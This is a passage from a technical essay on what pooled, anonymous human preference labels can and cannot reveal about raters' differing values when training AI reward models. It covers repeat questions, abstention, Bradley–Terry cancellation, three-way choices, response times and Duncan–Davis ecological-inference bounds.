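Lopsided shares can mislead as well. If 70% of choices favour A, then $\mu = 0.4$. It could be that 70% of raters always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, which makes $\tau = 0.84$. It could also be that 40% always prefer A and the other 60% have no preference, in which case nobody prefers B and every choice of it came from a coin toss. The pooled share greatly narrows the possibilities only when choices are nearly unanimous. At a pooled share of 95%, at most 10% of judgements can lack a strict preference, and $\tau$ cannot exceed 0.19.

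Assuming that undecided raters choose by a fair coin flip makes anonymous data look more informative than they are. In a constructed case, 30% of raters prefer A, 30% prefer B, and the remaining 40% have no preference but pick A because it is longer. A gets 70% of the pooled choices, although preferences are evenly split. If undecided raters lean one way, anonymous choices no longer identify even the average direction of preference.

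### Asking again, and letting raters decline

A developer can recover persistent disagreement by asking some raters about the same pair twice. With labels of +1 and −1, two labels multiply to +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so the chance of disagreement is one half of one minus the average product. For two different raters, the average product is $\mu^2$. For two answers by the same rater, it is the average of $m^2$, which is $\mu^2 + \tau$. Subtracting gives

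$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two raters disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one rater gives two different answers.

Suppose two raters disagree 50% of the time, and a rater asked the same question twice gives a different answer 10% of the time. Then $\tau = 2 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 0.8$, out of a maximum of 1. Most of the disagreement is persistent, so averaging the answers would discard real differences between people. If raters contradicted themselves 50% of the time, $\tau$ would be zero, and the same 50% disagreement between raters would include no stable differences.

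This requires knowing that two answers came from the same rater, but not the rater's name, country or anything else about them. Not every comparison needs to be repeated, because the anonymous data already provide $D_{\text{different}}$. In the worked case, asking 100 raters twice would give an estimate of $\tau$ with a standard error of about 0.06.

The repeats must be independent, though. If half of the raters remember their first answer and repeat it, a true self-contradiction rate of 20% looks like 10%, and a true $\tau$ of 0.6 looks like 0.8. Stable differences between raters also need not reflect different values. As Saravanan and colleagues point out, two raters who read the instructions differently will disagree in the same way every time.

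Even a perfect measurement of $\tau$ does not determine the distribution. In one constructed population, half of the raters choose A about 95% of the time and half choose B about 95% of the time. In another, 40% always choose A, 40% always choose B and 20% toss a coin. Both populations split evenly between A and B overall and have a $\tau$ of 0.8. A third answer from each rater would not distinguish them, but a fourth would, though only by a small difference. All four answers agree for 80.5% of raters in the first population and 82.5% in the second.

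An option to abstain recovers the other missing quantity, $\alpha$, which equals the fraction of raters who abstain, provided that they do so exactly when they have no strict preference. The difference between the fractions choosing A and B is $\mu$. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* let raters abstain by choosing "neutral". But abstention gives no information about $\tau$. If nobody abstains and the choices split evenly, the raters may all be wavering, or they may form two groups with fixed, opposite preferences.

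Saravanan and colleagues checked this on simulated data. They created questions of three kinds, with high $\tau$, high $\alpha$ or neither, and gave all three the same pooled shares. A rule that used 512 anonymous labels per question classified them little better than chance. Adding repeats let it find the questions with high $\tau$, and adding abstention let it find those with high $\alpha$. It separated all three kinds reliably only when it had both. The simulation followed the theorem's assumptions, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether real raters abstain and repeat themselves as assumed.

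### Opposed preferences cancel

The theorem about $\tau$ and $\alpha$ treats each pair separately. A model that connects the pairs might extract more information, but *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that the obvious candidate, the Bradley–Terry model, is not enough when each rater makes a single two-way choice.

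They assume that known features describe each response, such as relevance or style, and that a rater's score for it is a weighted sum of those features. The vector of weights, $\beta$, differs between raters and captures what each one values. If $\delta$ is the first response's features minus the second's, a rater with weights $\beta$ picks the first with probability $\sigma(\beta\cdot\delta)$.

Now let half of the raters have weights $\beta$ and half have weights $-\beta$. Because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, the pooled share is

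$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta\cdot\delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta\cdot\delta) = \tfrac12$$

for every pair of responses. Two camps that want opposite things thus produce the same data as a population of raters who care about none of the features. Doubling everyone's weights would change nothing.

The cancellation is not confined to perfectly balanced populations. Write $h(z) = \sigma(z) - \tfrac12$ for the distance of the logistic curve from one half. This is an odd function, meaning that $h(-z) = -h(z)$. If $f(\beta)$ is the density of raters with weights $\beta$, the pooled share is

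$$p(\delta) = \tfrac12 + \int h(\beta\cdot\delta)\,f(\beta)\,d\beta.$$

The contributions of a rater at $\beta$ and a rater at $-\beta$ cancel, so the pooled shares depend only on the surplus $f(\beta) - f(-\beta)$. Any part of the distribution that is symmetric about zero has no effect on them.

Three constructed populations show how much anonymous two-way choices can leave undetermined about raters' values. The raters differ only in how they value caution. The last column gives the share of pooled choices that go to a response one unit more cautious than its rival.

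| Population | Weight +2 | Weight 0 | Weight −2 | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly indifferent | 30% | 70% | 0% | 61.4% |
| Mixed | 50% | 30% | 20% | 61.4% |
| Polarised | 65% | 0% | 35% | 61.4% |

In each population, raters with weight +2 outnumber those with weight −2 by 30 percentage points, so the populations' pooled shares are also equal for every other difference in caution. The fraction who dislike caution could be anything from zero to 35%.

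The average weight is 0.6 in all three populations. Pooled shares can reveal this average if scores are weighted sums of known features and the data include pairs that differ only slightly, because the logistic curve is almost a straight line near zero. (This did not help in the Pell Grant example, whose single pair involved large differences in utility.) The spread of the weights stays hidden, even though their variance is 0.84 in the mostly indifferent population and 3.64 in the polarised one.

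### When two types can be told apart

Some assumptions about the population restore identification. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assume exactly two types of rater, each following its own Bradley–Terry model. They prove that with five or more responses, the pooled shares almost always determine both sets of scores and the proportion of raters in each type.

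At least five responses are needed for the pooled shares to outnumber the unknowns. With five responses, each of the two types has four free score differences, and the size of one type is also unknown, so there are nine unknowns and ten shares. With four responses, there are seven unknowns and six shares. Having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution, so the researchers used computer algebra to verify that the solution is unique in one example with five responses. They then proved that uniqueness in such an example implies uniqueness in nearly all others.

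This helps explain why Dumoulin and colleagues could separate their two coffee drinkers. The simulation had exactly two raters, and the fitted model assumed that number.

"Almost always" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a population with randomly drawn scores has zero probability of being one. But exactly opposed types are among the exceptions, and populations close to them would take a great deal of data to identify. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that there are two types. Someone who fitted a two-type model to the mixed population in the caution example could match every pooled share with either the mostly indifferent population or the polarised one. Both answers would be wrong, and the fit would not reveal the error.

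*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, measures how well a good fit to pooled data can hide conflict between groups. It simulates two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes and fits one Bradley–Terry model to their pooled choices. The fitted weights are close to zero. The model's mean squared error is 0.008 for the pooled shares but 0.06 to 0.07 for the choices within each group, so its predictions are typically off by about 9 and 25 percentage points, respectively. As the simulated groups grow further apart, the ratio of within-group error to pooled error rises from 1.08 to 4.32.

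These figures show what happens when a developer fits one model to two groups, but they do not show that every method would fail. The paper states more generally that when groups conflict, pooled comparisons cannot identify both the groups' sizes and their preferences, however large the sample. This is true if the groups are exactly opposed or if the number of types is unknown. But if an analyst knows there are two groups, and they differ without being exactly opposed, the theorem by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggests that pooled comparisons can identify both sizes and preferences.

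The paper's practical proposal is still sound despite this objection. Under it, researchers on pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that serve people with different values, would disclose four things: the make-up of the groups, the uncertainty about preferences within each group, the size of the identification gap, and how far the results depend on the assumed mixture. The last disclosure would reveal the problem in the caution example, where changing the assumed mixture changes the answer but not the fit.

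### Many ensembles, one set of shares

A developer can train several reward models instead of one, so that their scores differ in the way raters' preferences do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, proposes a standard for such an ensemble. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted fraction of models that score one response higher equals the fraction of raters who prefer it. A developer can aim for this without knowing which rater made which choice.

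A small ensemble of reward models can come close to perfect calibration. If one could draw 25 raters at random, as in an opinion poll, and copy their preferences, the mean squared error between the ensemble's fractions and the true ones would be at most 0.01. But nobody observes those preferences in full, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even when the true fractions are known. They therefore add one reward model at a time, training each on the error that remains. The resulting ensembles were better calibrated than the best possible single reward model.

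An ensemble can be perfectly calibrated even if its members don't resemble actual raters. For both populations described at the start, an ensemble of two equally weighted models is perfectly calibrated if the models rank the responses A, B, C and C, B, A, or if they rank them B, A, C and C, A, B. If the raters belong to the first population, neither model in the second ensemble matches any rater's ranking.

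Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures fit the same shares, and they seek any calibrated ensemble rather than the true one. They also show how to remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, which makes the ensemble modestly less calibrated. This guards against extreme viewpoints, but it cannot detect viewpoints that no rater holds when every pair splits evenly, because any ranking then disagrees with a random rater half the time.

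Their framework also assumes that each rater has a fixed preference between any two responses. If raters split 50/50 because each chose at random, a calibrated ensemble would represent their indecision as two opposed viewpoints. This may do little harm if the aim is varied output, since sampling from the ensemble still reproduces the pooled shares, but presenting its members as descriptions of the raters would be a serious error.

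### One choice among three

Asking each rater to choose among all three responses at once distinguishes the two populations described at the start. Nobody in the first population picks B, but half of the second does. Raters need to answer only once and can stay anonymous.

Chidambaram and colleagues show that a choice among three can also solve the problem of opposed weights. They rely on a theorem from economics by Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, which concerns consumers choosing between products. With three options, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

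$$P(A) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)} + e^{r(C)}},$$

where $r$ is a rater's score for a response.

The populations in the caution example, which gave identical pooled shares in two-way choices, differ when raters choose among three responses. When one response is a unit more cautious than two equally cautious rivals, raters choose it 46.9% of the time in the mostly indifferent population, 50.6% in the mixed one and 53.4% in the polarised one.

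When two responses are equally good, each has a one-half chance of being chosen. A preference for one raises its chance exactly as much as an equal preference against it would lower it, so opposite preferences cancel. When three responses are equally good, each has a one-third chance. A preference for one of them can raise its chance by up to two thirds, but a preference against it can lower its chance by at most one third, so opposite preferences no longer cancel.

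A series expansion makes this precise. For a single feature in which the responses differ by a small amount $\delta$, the pooled shares are

$$p_{\text{two}} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14\,\delta\,\mathbb{E}[\beta] - \tfrac1{48}\,\delta^3\,\mathbb{E}[\beta^3] + \dots$$

$$p_{\text{three}} = \tfrac13 + \tfrac29\,\delta\,\mathbb{E}[\beta] + \tfrac1{27}\,\delta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\beta^2] + \dots$$

The two-way formula contains only odd powers. The three-way formula has a squared term, so the share's curvature in $\delta$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\beta^2]$ and hence the spread of the weights. Higher terms give further moments, and together the moments can determine the whole distribution.

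The conclusion depends on several assumptions, which Chidambaram and colleagues take over from the economic theorem:

- Each rater's score is a weighted sum of known features, and the randomness in choices has the logistic form.
- The features vary continuously around zero and in every direction, so that the data can separate their effects.
- A rater's weights are independent of the responses that the rater sees.
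- The moments of the weights do not grow too fast, which ensures that only one distribution has those moments. Common distributions such as the normal satisfy this condition.

Assigning prompts and responses at random makes the weights independent of the features. This independence may fail when users write their own prompts, because what they ask about can reflect what they value. The requirement that the features be known is harder to meet. A shopper's options have a price and a size, but nobody has a complete list of the features by which people judge text, and a writer cannot adjust most of them by arbitrarily small amounts.

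Without features to connect the responses, even larger menus cannot distinguish some different populations. In one hypothetical population, half of the raters rank four responses A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. Whichever two, three or four responses the raters choose from, each response receives the same share in both populations. The populations differ only in whether the raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and one choice per rater cannot show that. A model with features addresses this by assuming that a taste revealed in one choice carries over to others, but it needs responses that combine the relevant features.

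Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated users who picked the phrase that best suited their personality. Of these, 30% had one set of weights over five personality traits, 30% had exactly the opposite weights, and 40% had a third set. Each user made one choice, from either two phrases or three. An algorithm then sorted the users into hidden types and trained a language model for each type. The table shows how often the best model for each type ranked phrases as that type would.

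| Training data | First type | Opposite type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between two, types hidden | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One choice among three, types hidden | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding the third option improved accuracy for the opposed types, as the theory predicts, but slightly reduced it for the remaining type. Accuracy for all three types stayed well below what the researchers reached when they knew each user's type and had ample data. Identification guarantees success with unlimited data but gives little indication of how much data is enough. A choice among three options also carries more information than a choice between two, so part of the gain might have appeared even if the opposed types' preferences had not cancelled out in the two-way choices.

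Another solution would be to collect many two-way choices from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number of varied comparisons each rater must make grows with the number of features, so a realistic reward model would require a lot of them. Their calculation also starts from the rater's probability of choosing each response, which a single answer does not reveal.

### What response times add

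People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they are torn. If an even split comes from two camps with strong opposite preferences, both camps should therefore answer faster than indifferent raters would. An interface can record response times without asking raters anything more, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that this costs almost nothing.

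*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. The model treats a decision as a random walk that starts at 0 and ends when it reaches $b$, where the rater chooses the first response, or $-b$, where the rater chooses the second. The walk's drift $v$ is the rater's utility for the first response minus their utility for the second, so the walk tends towards the response they value more. The rater chooses the first response with probability $\sigma(2bv)$, so without response times the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

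In the constructed Pell Grant example, the minority's preference is four times as strong as the majority's, so under this model the minority would decide in about half the time. Including decision times in the data would show that the response mentioning the grant is better on average, although choices alone put the other response slightly ahead.

The estimator multiplies each choice, $z_i = \pm1$, by a weight that depends on the response time $t_i$, and then takes the average:

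$$\hat\mu = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,w_b(t_i).$$

The weight $w_b$ is large for very quick answers and close to zero for very slow ones. Echenique and colleagues derive the only smooth weight that makes the estimate correct on average for every possible distribution of preferences. Here $\hat\mu$ estimates the average utility difference, not the average direction of choices. They estimate the boundary $b$ from the same data, using mainly the fastest answers, and need only one choice from each anonymous rater.

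Adding response times to two-way choices on a single pair identifies the average preference, which the choices alone cannot do. The estimator does not show how preferences are distributed among raters. It gives zero both for two equally large, exactly opposed camps and for a population of indifferent raters, even though response times differ between the two populations.

The method was tested on real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The data linked each person's choices, which made it possible to fit a Bradley–Terry model to each individual and average the results as a benchmark. The task was then to recover that average from up to 5,000 pooled choices with identities hidden. Success was measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. The Bradley–Terry model fitted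 to the pooled choices levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, and the method with response times reached about 0.998. The improvement is consistent but small, because pooling had introduced little error. The benchmark is only an estimate of what these people wanted, since it is an average of fitted models.

Comparisons of long texts would be a harder test. The method assumes that all raters share the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious about committing to an answer. If they are not, a slow, careful rater with strong views would look lukewarm. Reading time also has to be subtracted from the total, and for two long responses it may exceed the time spent deciding. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but their experiment involved only amounts of money and delays.

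*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add information mainly when preferences are strong, which is when choices alone are least informative. Someone who almost always picks the same response can still pick it faster when their preference is stronger. For weak preferences, response times add little but do no harm. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that the distribution of response times can often reveal which option a person prefers without any assumption about the shape of the noise in their choices. According to Echenique and colleagues, the standard preference datasets for language models did not include response times as of May 2026, so developers could not apply these methods to them.

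## Bounds that need no assumptions about raters

In the constructed batch of religious and secular raters, religious raters supplied 40% of the comparisons and secular raters 60%. Across the batch, 58% of choices favoured the reply that affirms the user's faith. Even if religious raters chose that reply every time, they would account for only 40 of those 58 percentage points. Secular raters must have supplied at least the other 18, so they chose that reply in at least 30% of their own comparisons. This bound holds whatever the raters believe and however they decide.

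In 1953 the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis turned this kind of reasoning into a general method, in *An Alternative to Ecological Correlation*. It starts from the accounting identity, $T = Xb + (1-X)w$, and solves for the group's share:

$$b = \frac{T-(1-X)\,w}{X}.$$

Nobody observes $w$, but as a share it must lie between 0 and 1. So $b$ is highest if nobody outside the group chose A ($w=0$) and lowest if everyone outside it did ($w=1$). Since $b$ must also stay between 0 and 1,

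$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{T-(1-X)}{X}\right)\ \le\ b\ \le\ \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{T}{X}\right).$$

The same steps with the roles swapped give

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{T-X}{1-X}\right)\ \le\ w\ \le\ \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{T}{1-X}\right).$$

No cleverer calculation can narrow these limits without further information, because every value of $b$ between them goes with a possible value of $w$.

### Which batches are informative

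Three constructed batches show how much the limits depend on the data. The same group of raters takes part in each.

| Batch | Group share $X$ | Pooled share $T$ | Group's share $b$ | Everyone else's share $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 30% | 62% | 0 to 1 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| Lopsided | 30% | 90% | 0.67 to 1 | 0.86 to 1 |
| Homogeneous | 90% | 62% | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0 to 1 |

In the mixed batch, 62% of choices went to A and 38% to B. All of the group's choices could be among those for A or among those for B, so the group may have chosen A every time or never. In the lopsided batch, only 10% of choices went to B. Even if the group made all of them, they would be a third of its comparisons, so it chose A at least 67% of the time. In the homogeneous batch, the group made 90% of the comparisons, so it chose A between 58% and 69% of the time, however the other raters chose. The batch reveals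 nothing about those other raters' choices.

The bounds are therefore informative when answers are lopsided or batches are homogeneous, but not when a mixed batch splits evenly. The width of the interval for $b$ is the smallest of $X$, $1-X$, $T$ and $1-T$, divided by $X$. Wide bounds on nearly even splits are a problem for studying values, because those are the pairs that divide raters most. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (McCartan and Kuriwaki, 2026) reports that in election data too, the bounds are often too wide to be useful, and the intervals for different groups almost always overlap.

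*Cross-Level/Ecological Inference* (Cho and Manski, 2008) reproduces an example from Duncan and Davis in which the same totals give a wide interval for nonwhite women and a narrow one for white women. Chicago had 409,853 employed women in 1940, of whom 27,601 were nonwhite and 33,674 worked in domestic service. These totals allow the share of nonwhite women in domestic service to be anything from 0% to 100%. But there were more domestic workers than nonwhite women, so at least 6,073 domestic workers were white, and the share of white women in domestic service was between 1.6% and 8.8%.

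A single batch can never prove that two groups differ, since $b = w = T$ always satisfies the identity. Several batches together sometimes can. If $N_i$ is the number of comparisons in batch $i$, the group's share over all batches, $B$, satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_i N_i \max(0,\,T_i+X_i-1)}{\sum_i N_i X_i}\ \le\ B\ \le\ \frac{\sum_i N_i \min(T_i,\,X_i)}{\sum_i N_i X_i}.$$

Suppose a group supplies 95% of the labels in one constructed batch, where 90% of choices favour A, and 5% of the labels in a second batch of the same size, where 20% do. Across both batches, the group must have chosen A at least 85% of the time, and everyone else at most 25% of the time. This proves that the group's labels differ from everyone else's, but the difference may exist only because the two batches come from different countries.

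The formula also gives a developer a reason to store batches separately, because merging them can widen the bounds but never narrow them. If the mixed and homogeneous batches each contain 1,000 comparisons, the overall share of the group's choices that favoured A lies between 0.43 and 0.77. A developer who merged the batches first would know only that the group supplied 60% of the comparisons and that 62% of all choices favoured A, so the bounds would be 0.37 and 1.

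Calculating these bounds requires knowing how much of the data the group supplied, which developers rarely publish, but an approximate figure still helps. If the group supplied between 20% and 40% of the lopsided batch, its share of choices for A is at least 0.50, the lower limit for a group that supplied 20%. If it may have supplied less than 10%, all its choices could have been B, so the lower limit is zero.

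### Unanimous batches reveal every label

When every choice in a batch favours A, the bounds collapse to $b = w = 1$. The same holds for any group, even a group of one. Pooling then protects nobody's privacy, because anyone who learns that a person judged pairs in that batch also learns what the person chose.

Nearly unanimous batches reveal almost as much as unanimous ones. If 99% of choices favour A and a group supplied 30% of the comparisons, at least 96.7% of the group's choices were for A. A dissenter can learn more than an outsider. If ten raters make one choice each and nine choose A, the rater who chose B knows that the other nine all chose A.

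Raters in small batches are especially exposed. Many preference datasets have only one rater per pair. A batch of one is always unanimous, so the label reveals that rater's choice, and the rater's privacy depends entirely on nobody finding out who judged the pair.

### How many raters hold two preferences

The same arithmetic limits how many raters can hold a combination of preferences. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. Then 30% lack the first preference and 40% lack the second, so at most 70% lack one or both, and at least 30% hold both. At most 60% can hold both, since only 60% prefer B to C.

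This is the Duncan–Davis calculation with a different kind of group. Take the raters who prefer A to B as the group, so that $X = 0.7$, and let $T = 0.6$ be the share of all raters who prefer B to C. The fraction with both preferences is $Xb$, and multiplying the limits for $b$ by $X$ gives

$$\max(0,\ X+T-1)\ \le\ Xb\ \le\ \min(X,\ T).$$

A third pooled share can tighten the limits if every rater has a fixed ranking, because raters who prefer A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If only 40% of raters prefer A to C, the fraction who hold both of the other preferences lies between 30% and 40%.

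The limits assume that both shares describe the same population and that each label records a stable preference without error. If labels contain errors, the true fraction can fall outside the limits. For example, if raters mistakenly pick the response they like less 10% of the time, observed shares of 70% and 60% correspond to true shares of 75% and 62.5%, and the fraction who hold both preferences lies between 37.5% and 62.5%. If raters have no stable preferences and choose at random with probabilities equal to the observed shares, none of them holds either preference.

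The bounds soon become very wide as more preferences are combined. If 90% of raters hold each of ten preferences, the fraction who hold all ten could be anywhere from zero to 90%, so the ten preferences together may not describe any actual rater.

Combinations of personal traits raise the same difficulty. Suppose a vendor reports that women made 50% of the comparisons and people under 30 made 40%. Young women then made between 0% and 40%, so an analyst must bound their share of the comparisons before bounding their choices. Moon (2025), in *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model*, applied this approach to school exams in Rhode Island, which publishes pass rates and separate figures for race, economic disadvantage and English-language learning. Among pupils who were neither disadvantaged nor learning English, the difference between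 white and non-white pass rates in mathematics could lie anywhere from −97 to +90 percentage points. Assuming that disadvantaged pupils never do better than otherwise similar pupils in their county raised the lower limit only to −91.

### From labels to values

If the counts for a batch are right, the Duncan–Davis bounds are certain for that batch. They have no sampling error because they describe only the labels in it. The bounds alone are not enough to draw conclusions about the group's values.

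Some labels may not match what raters would choose on reflection. If at most a fraction $e$ of the group's labels are wrong in this sense, each limit can move outwards by $e$. In the homogeneous batch, an error rate of up to 10% widens the interval from 0.58–0.69 to 0.48–0.79, which no longer guarantees that most of the group's considered choices favour A. Errors distort the result most when they all go in one direction, for example because raters pick the longer response when they cannot decide.

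The raters also have to resemble the people they are meant to represent. If a batch contains 500 comparisons by religious Brazilians who work for one data vendor, the bounds apply only to those 500 comparisons. Extending them to religious Brazilians in general requires a random sample, or an argument that working for the vendor has little to do with the preferences in question. Even then, $b$ is an average and does not show how the group's members differ.

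### Assuming that some batches are alike

Cho and Manski place methods for ecological inference on a continuum. At one end, analysts make no assumptions and accept a range. At the other, they make strong assumptions to get a single number, which is badly wrong if the assumptions are. Several methods fall in between.

*Regressions, Short and Long* (Cross and Manski, 2000) studies how to combine a dataset that links outcomes to places with another that links groups to places. With two possible outcomes, its limits for a single group are the same as those of Duncan and Davis, but the method also covers graded outcomes and any number of groups. Suppose raters score a batch of responses from 1 to 5 and use each score equally often. If a group supplied 30% of the scores, its lowest possible average is 1.33, which occurs if its scores are the lowest 30% in the batch, and its highest is 4.67, which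 occurs if they are the highest 30%. Several groups cannot all have supplied the highest scores, so the limits for one group depend on what the analyst assumes about the others.

Cross and Manski then consider assumptions under which some feature of the batch makes no difference. For raters, this could mean that within a country, religious raters' average choices are the same whichever vendor hired them, and so are secular raters'. Vendors in that country would then share the same $b$ and $w$, which must satisfy every vendor's identity. If two vendors have different group shares, their identities give point estimates of $b$ and $w$, as in ecological regression.

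The data can refute this assumption. The mixed and lopsided batches have the same group share but pooled shares of 62% and 90%, so no single pair of $b$ and $w$ fits both. If they came from two vendors in one country, and the gap was too large to be chance, the vendors' raters must differ in some way the assumption ignores. Moon found that the Rhode Island data refuted the assumption that pupils with the same three traits have the same pass rate in every county, because no possible values fit both the assumption and the data.

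An analyst could make the weaker assumption that the group chooses alike in all three constructed batches, while everyone else may vary. The group's share must then satisfy all three intervals, which leaves only 0.67 to 0.69. But everyone else would then have to favour A about 60% of the time in the mixed batch, at least 99% in the lopsided one and at most 20% in the homogeneous one. If other raters change that much from batch to batch, it is hard to believe that the group does not change at all.

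### Letting choices change with the mix

Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, allow both groups to change, but only along straight lines. On average,

$$b = b_0 + b_1X, \qquad w = w_0 + w_1X,$$

and individual batches may scatter around these lines. For raters, this would mean that each extra percentage point of religious raters in a batch goes with the same change in religious raters' average choice, and likewise for secular raters, with a slope of their own.

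Putting the lines into the accounting identity gives a curve for the average pooled share:

$$T = w_0 + (b_0-w_0+w_1)X + (b_1-w_1)X^2.$$

Enough batches with different mixes determine the curve's three coefficients, but the two lines have four unknown numbers, so one of them, $w_1$, remains free. Jiang and colleagues limit $w_1$ by requiring both lines to stay within the Duncan–Davis bounds.

In their simplest example, the pooled share is 10% in every batch, and the group shares are spread evenly from zero to 100%. The intercept $w_0$ must be 0.1. If $w_1$ were below −0.1, $w$ would be negative in batches made up almost entirely of the group. If $w_1$ were above 0.1, $b$ would be negative in batches with almost none of the group. These limits on $w_1$ put the group's overall share between 0.067 and 0.133. The Duncan–Davis bounds for the same data are 0.01 and 0.19.

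To test the method, Jiang and colleagues collected 459 datasets in which the true answer was known, such as literacy by race and mortality by gender. They widened each interval to allow for sampling error and kept a dataset only if it passed two checks that don't require knowing the true answer. The new limits had to overlap the Duncan–Davis bounds, and the Duncan–Davis interval had to be narrower than 0.7. The final interval contained the true answer in 177 of the 181 datasets that passed, or about 98%, and was on average 45% narrower than the Duncan–Davis interval. With the overlap check alone, 289 datasets passed, and the interval contained the true answer in 94% of them.

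The published version, *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2019), used 8,430 datasets and supersedes these figures. Of the real datasets, 88% met its selection rule. For those, the intervals were about 44% narrower than the Duncan–Davis bounds and contained the truth about 99% of the time. For the other 12%, the method uses the Duncan–Davis bounds.

None of these tests used preference data, and there are reasons to expect more trouble there. In the 2018 version, most of the failures were datasets about gender, in which nearly every area was close to half male and half female. A vendor that recruits equal numbers of men and women for every project would produce the same kind of data. It is also not obvious why raters' choices should follow a straight line. People who work alone at a screen may never learn who else is in their batch, so any link between their choices and the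 batch's makeup has to come from something that varies with it, such as the country, the language or the vendor's instructions.

The overlap check does not catch every failure. Jiang and colleagues construct a case in which both groups' shares follow curves that cancel exactly, leaving a pooled share of one third in every batch. The method then puts the group's overall share between 0.22 and 0.44, but the true value is 0.17. More batches would not reveal the mistake, because straight lines fit the totals perfectly. The Duncan–Davis bounds, 0.11 to 0.56, do contain the truth. (Gary King's 1997 method also uses these bounds, within a statistical model of how $b$ and $w$ vary between precincts.)

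### Assuming only a direction

Someone may be confident that religious raters like a faith-affirming reply at least as much as secular raters do, without knowing by how much. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, show what such an assumption is worth. Within one batch it puts the group's share at or above the pooled share and everyone else's at or below it:

$$T \le b \le \min\!\left(1,\frac{T}{X}\right), \qquad \max\!\left(0,\frac{T-X}{1-X}\right) \le w \le T.$$

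In the mixed batch, the group's interval shrinks from 0–1 to 0.62–1, and everyone else's shrinks from 0.46–0.89 to 0.46–0.62. In the homogeneous batch, the group's interval becomes 0.62–0.69. The assumption does not show that the groups differ, because it still permits $b = w$.

With several batches, it also helps to know whether raters of the same group choose A more often in batches that contain more of the group. Elzayn and colleagues call it contextual reinforcement when this difference between batches has the same direction as the difference between groups within a batch. An analyst can assume reinforcement without knowing the direction.

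In a constructed example, two batches contain the same number of choices. The group makes 20% of the choices in the first batch, where 40% of all choices favour A, and 80% in the second, where 70% do. Without assumptions, the group's overall share of choices for A minus everyone else's lies between −0.10 and +0.70. If the group and everyone else chose alike within each batch, the difference would be 0.18, because the group is concentrated in the batch where A is chosen more often. If each chose the same way in both batches, the difference would be 0.50. Under contextual reinforcement, the true difference lies between 0.18 and 0.50. Group differences within batches add to the 0.18, while the 0.50 is too high because it includes a change that affected everyone in the batch, not only the group.

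Elzayn and colleagues applied this to COVID-19 vaccination in 3,115 American counties, using each county's vaccination rate at the end of 2021 and its Republican vote share in 2020. They wanted to find the vaccination rate among Republicans minus the rate among other voters.

| Assumption | Difference in vaccination rates, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −77.4 to +52.8 |
| Within a county, Republicans are no more likely to be vaccinated | −77.4 to −5.5 |
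| Voters of either kind are no more likely to be vaccinated in more Republican counties | −47.9 to +52.8 |
| Contextual reinforcement | −47.9 to −5.5 |

Assuming contextual reinforcement shortens the interval by two thirds and determines the sign of the gap, but the gap could still be anywhere from 6 to 48 points, and those two extremes would call for different health campaigns. Elzayn and colleagues expected reinforcement because vaccine scepticism among Republicans could also affect their neighbours through local norms and policies. They checked this on about 1.3 million people whose health records they could match to voter registrations. Registered Republicans had lower vaccination rates than registered Democrats in similar counties, and both groups had lower rates where more people voted Republican.

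Reinforcement among raters is plausible when batches are countries and the question concerns religion, because living in a religious country may make even secular residents more comfortable with a reply that mentions faith. It is less plausible when a group's presence provokes a reaction from others. In North Carolina in 1968, for example, white support for George Wallace was higher in counties with more Black residents, so an analyst who assumed reinforcement would conclude that Black voters favoured him.

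A developer could guard against this mistake by recording rater identities and group membership for a small part of each batch. Estimating the direction of the two differences takes far fewer of these linked comparisons than measuring every group's preferences, and the developer could then calculate the bounds from the remaining anonymous data.

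## Simpson's paradox in pooled preferences

In Simpson's paradox, a relationship that holds in every part of a dataset disappears or reverses in the combined data. Karl Pearson and Udny Yule described similar effects in 1899 and 1903, and the name refers to a 1951 paper by the statistician Edward Simpson. In pooled preference data, the paradox can lead a reward model to score style Q above style P even though every group of raters prefers P.

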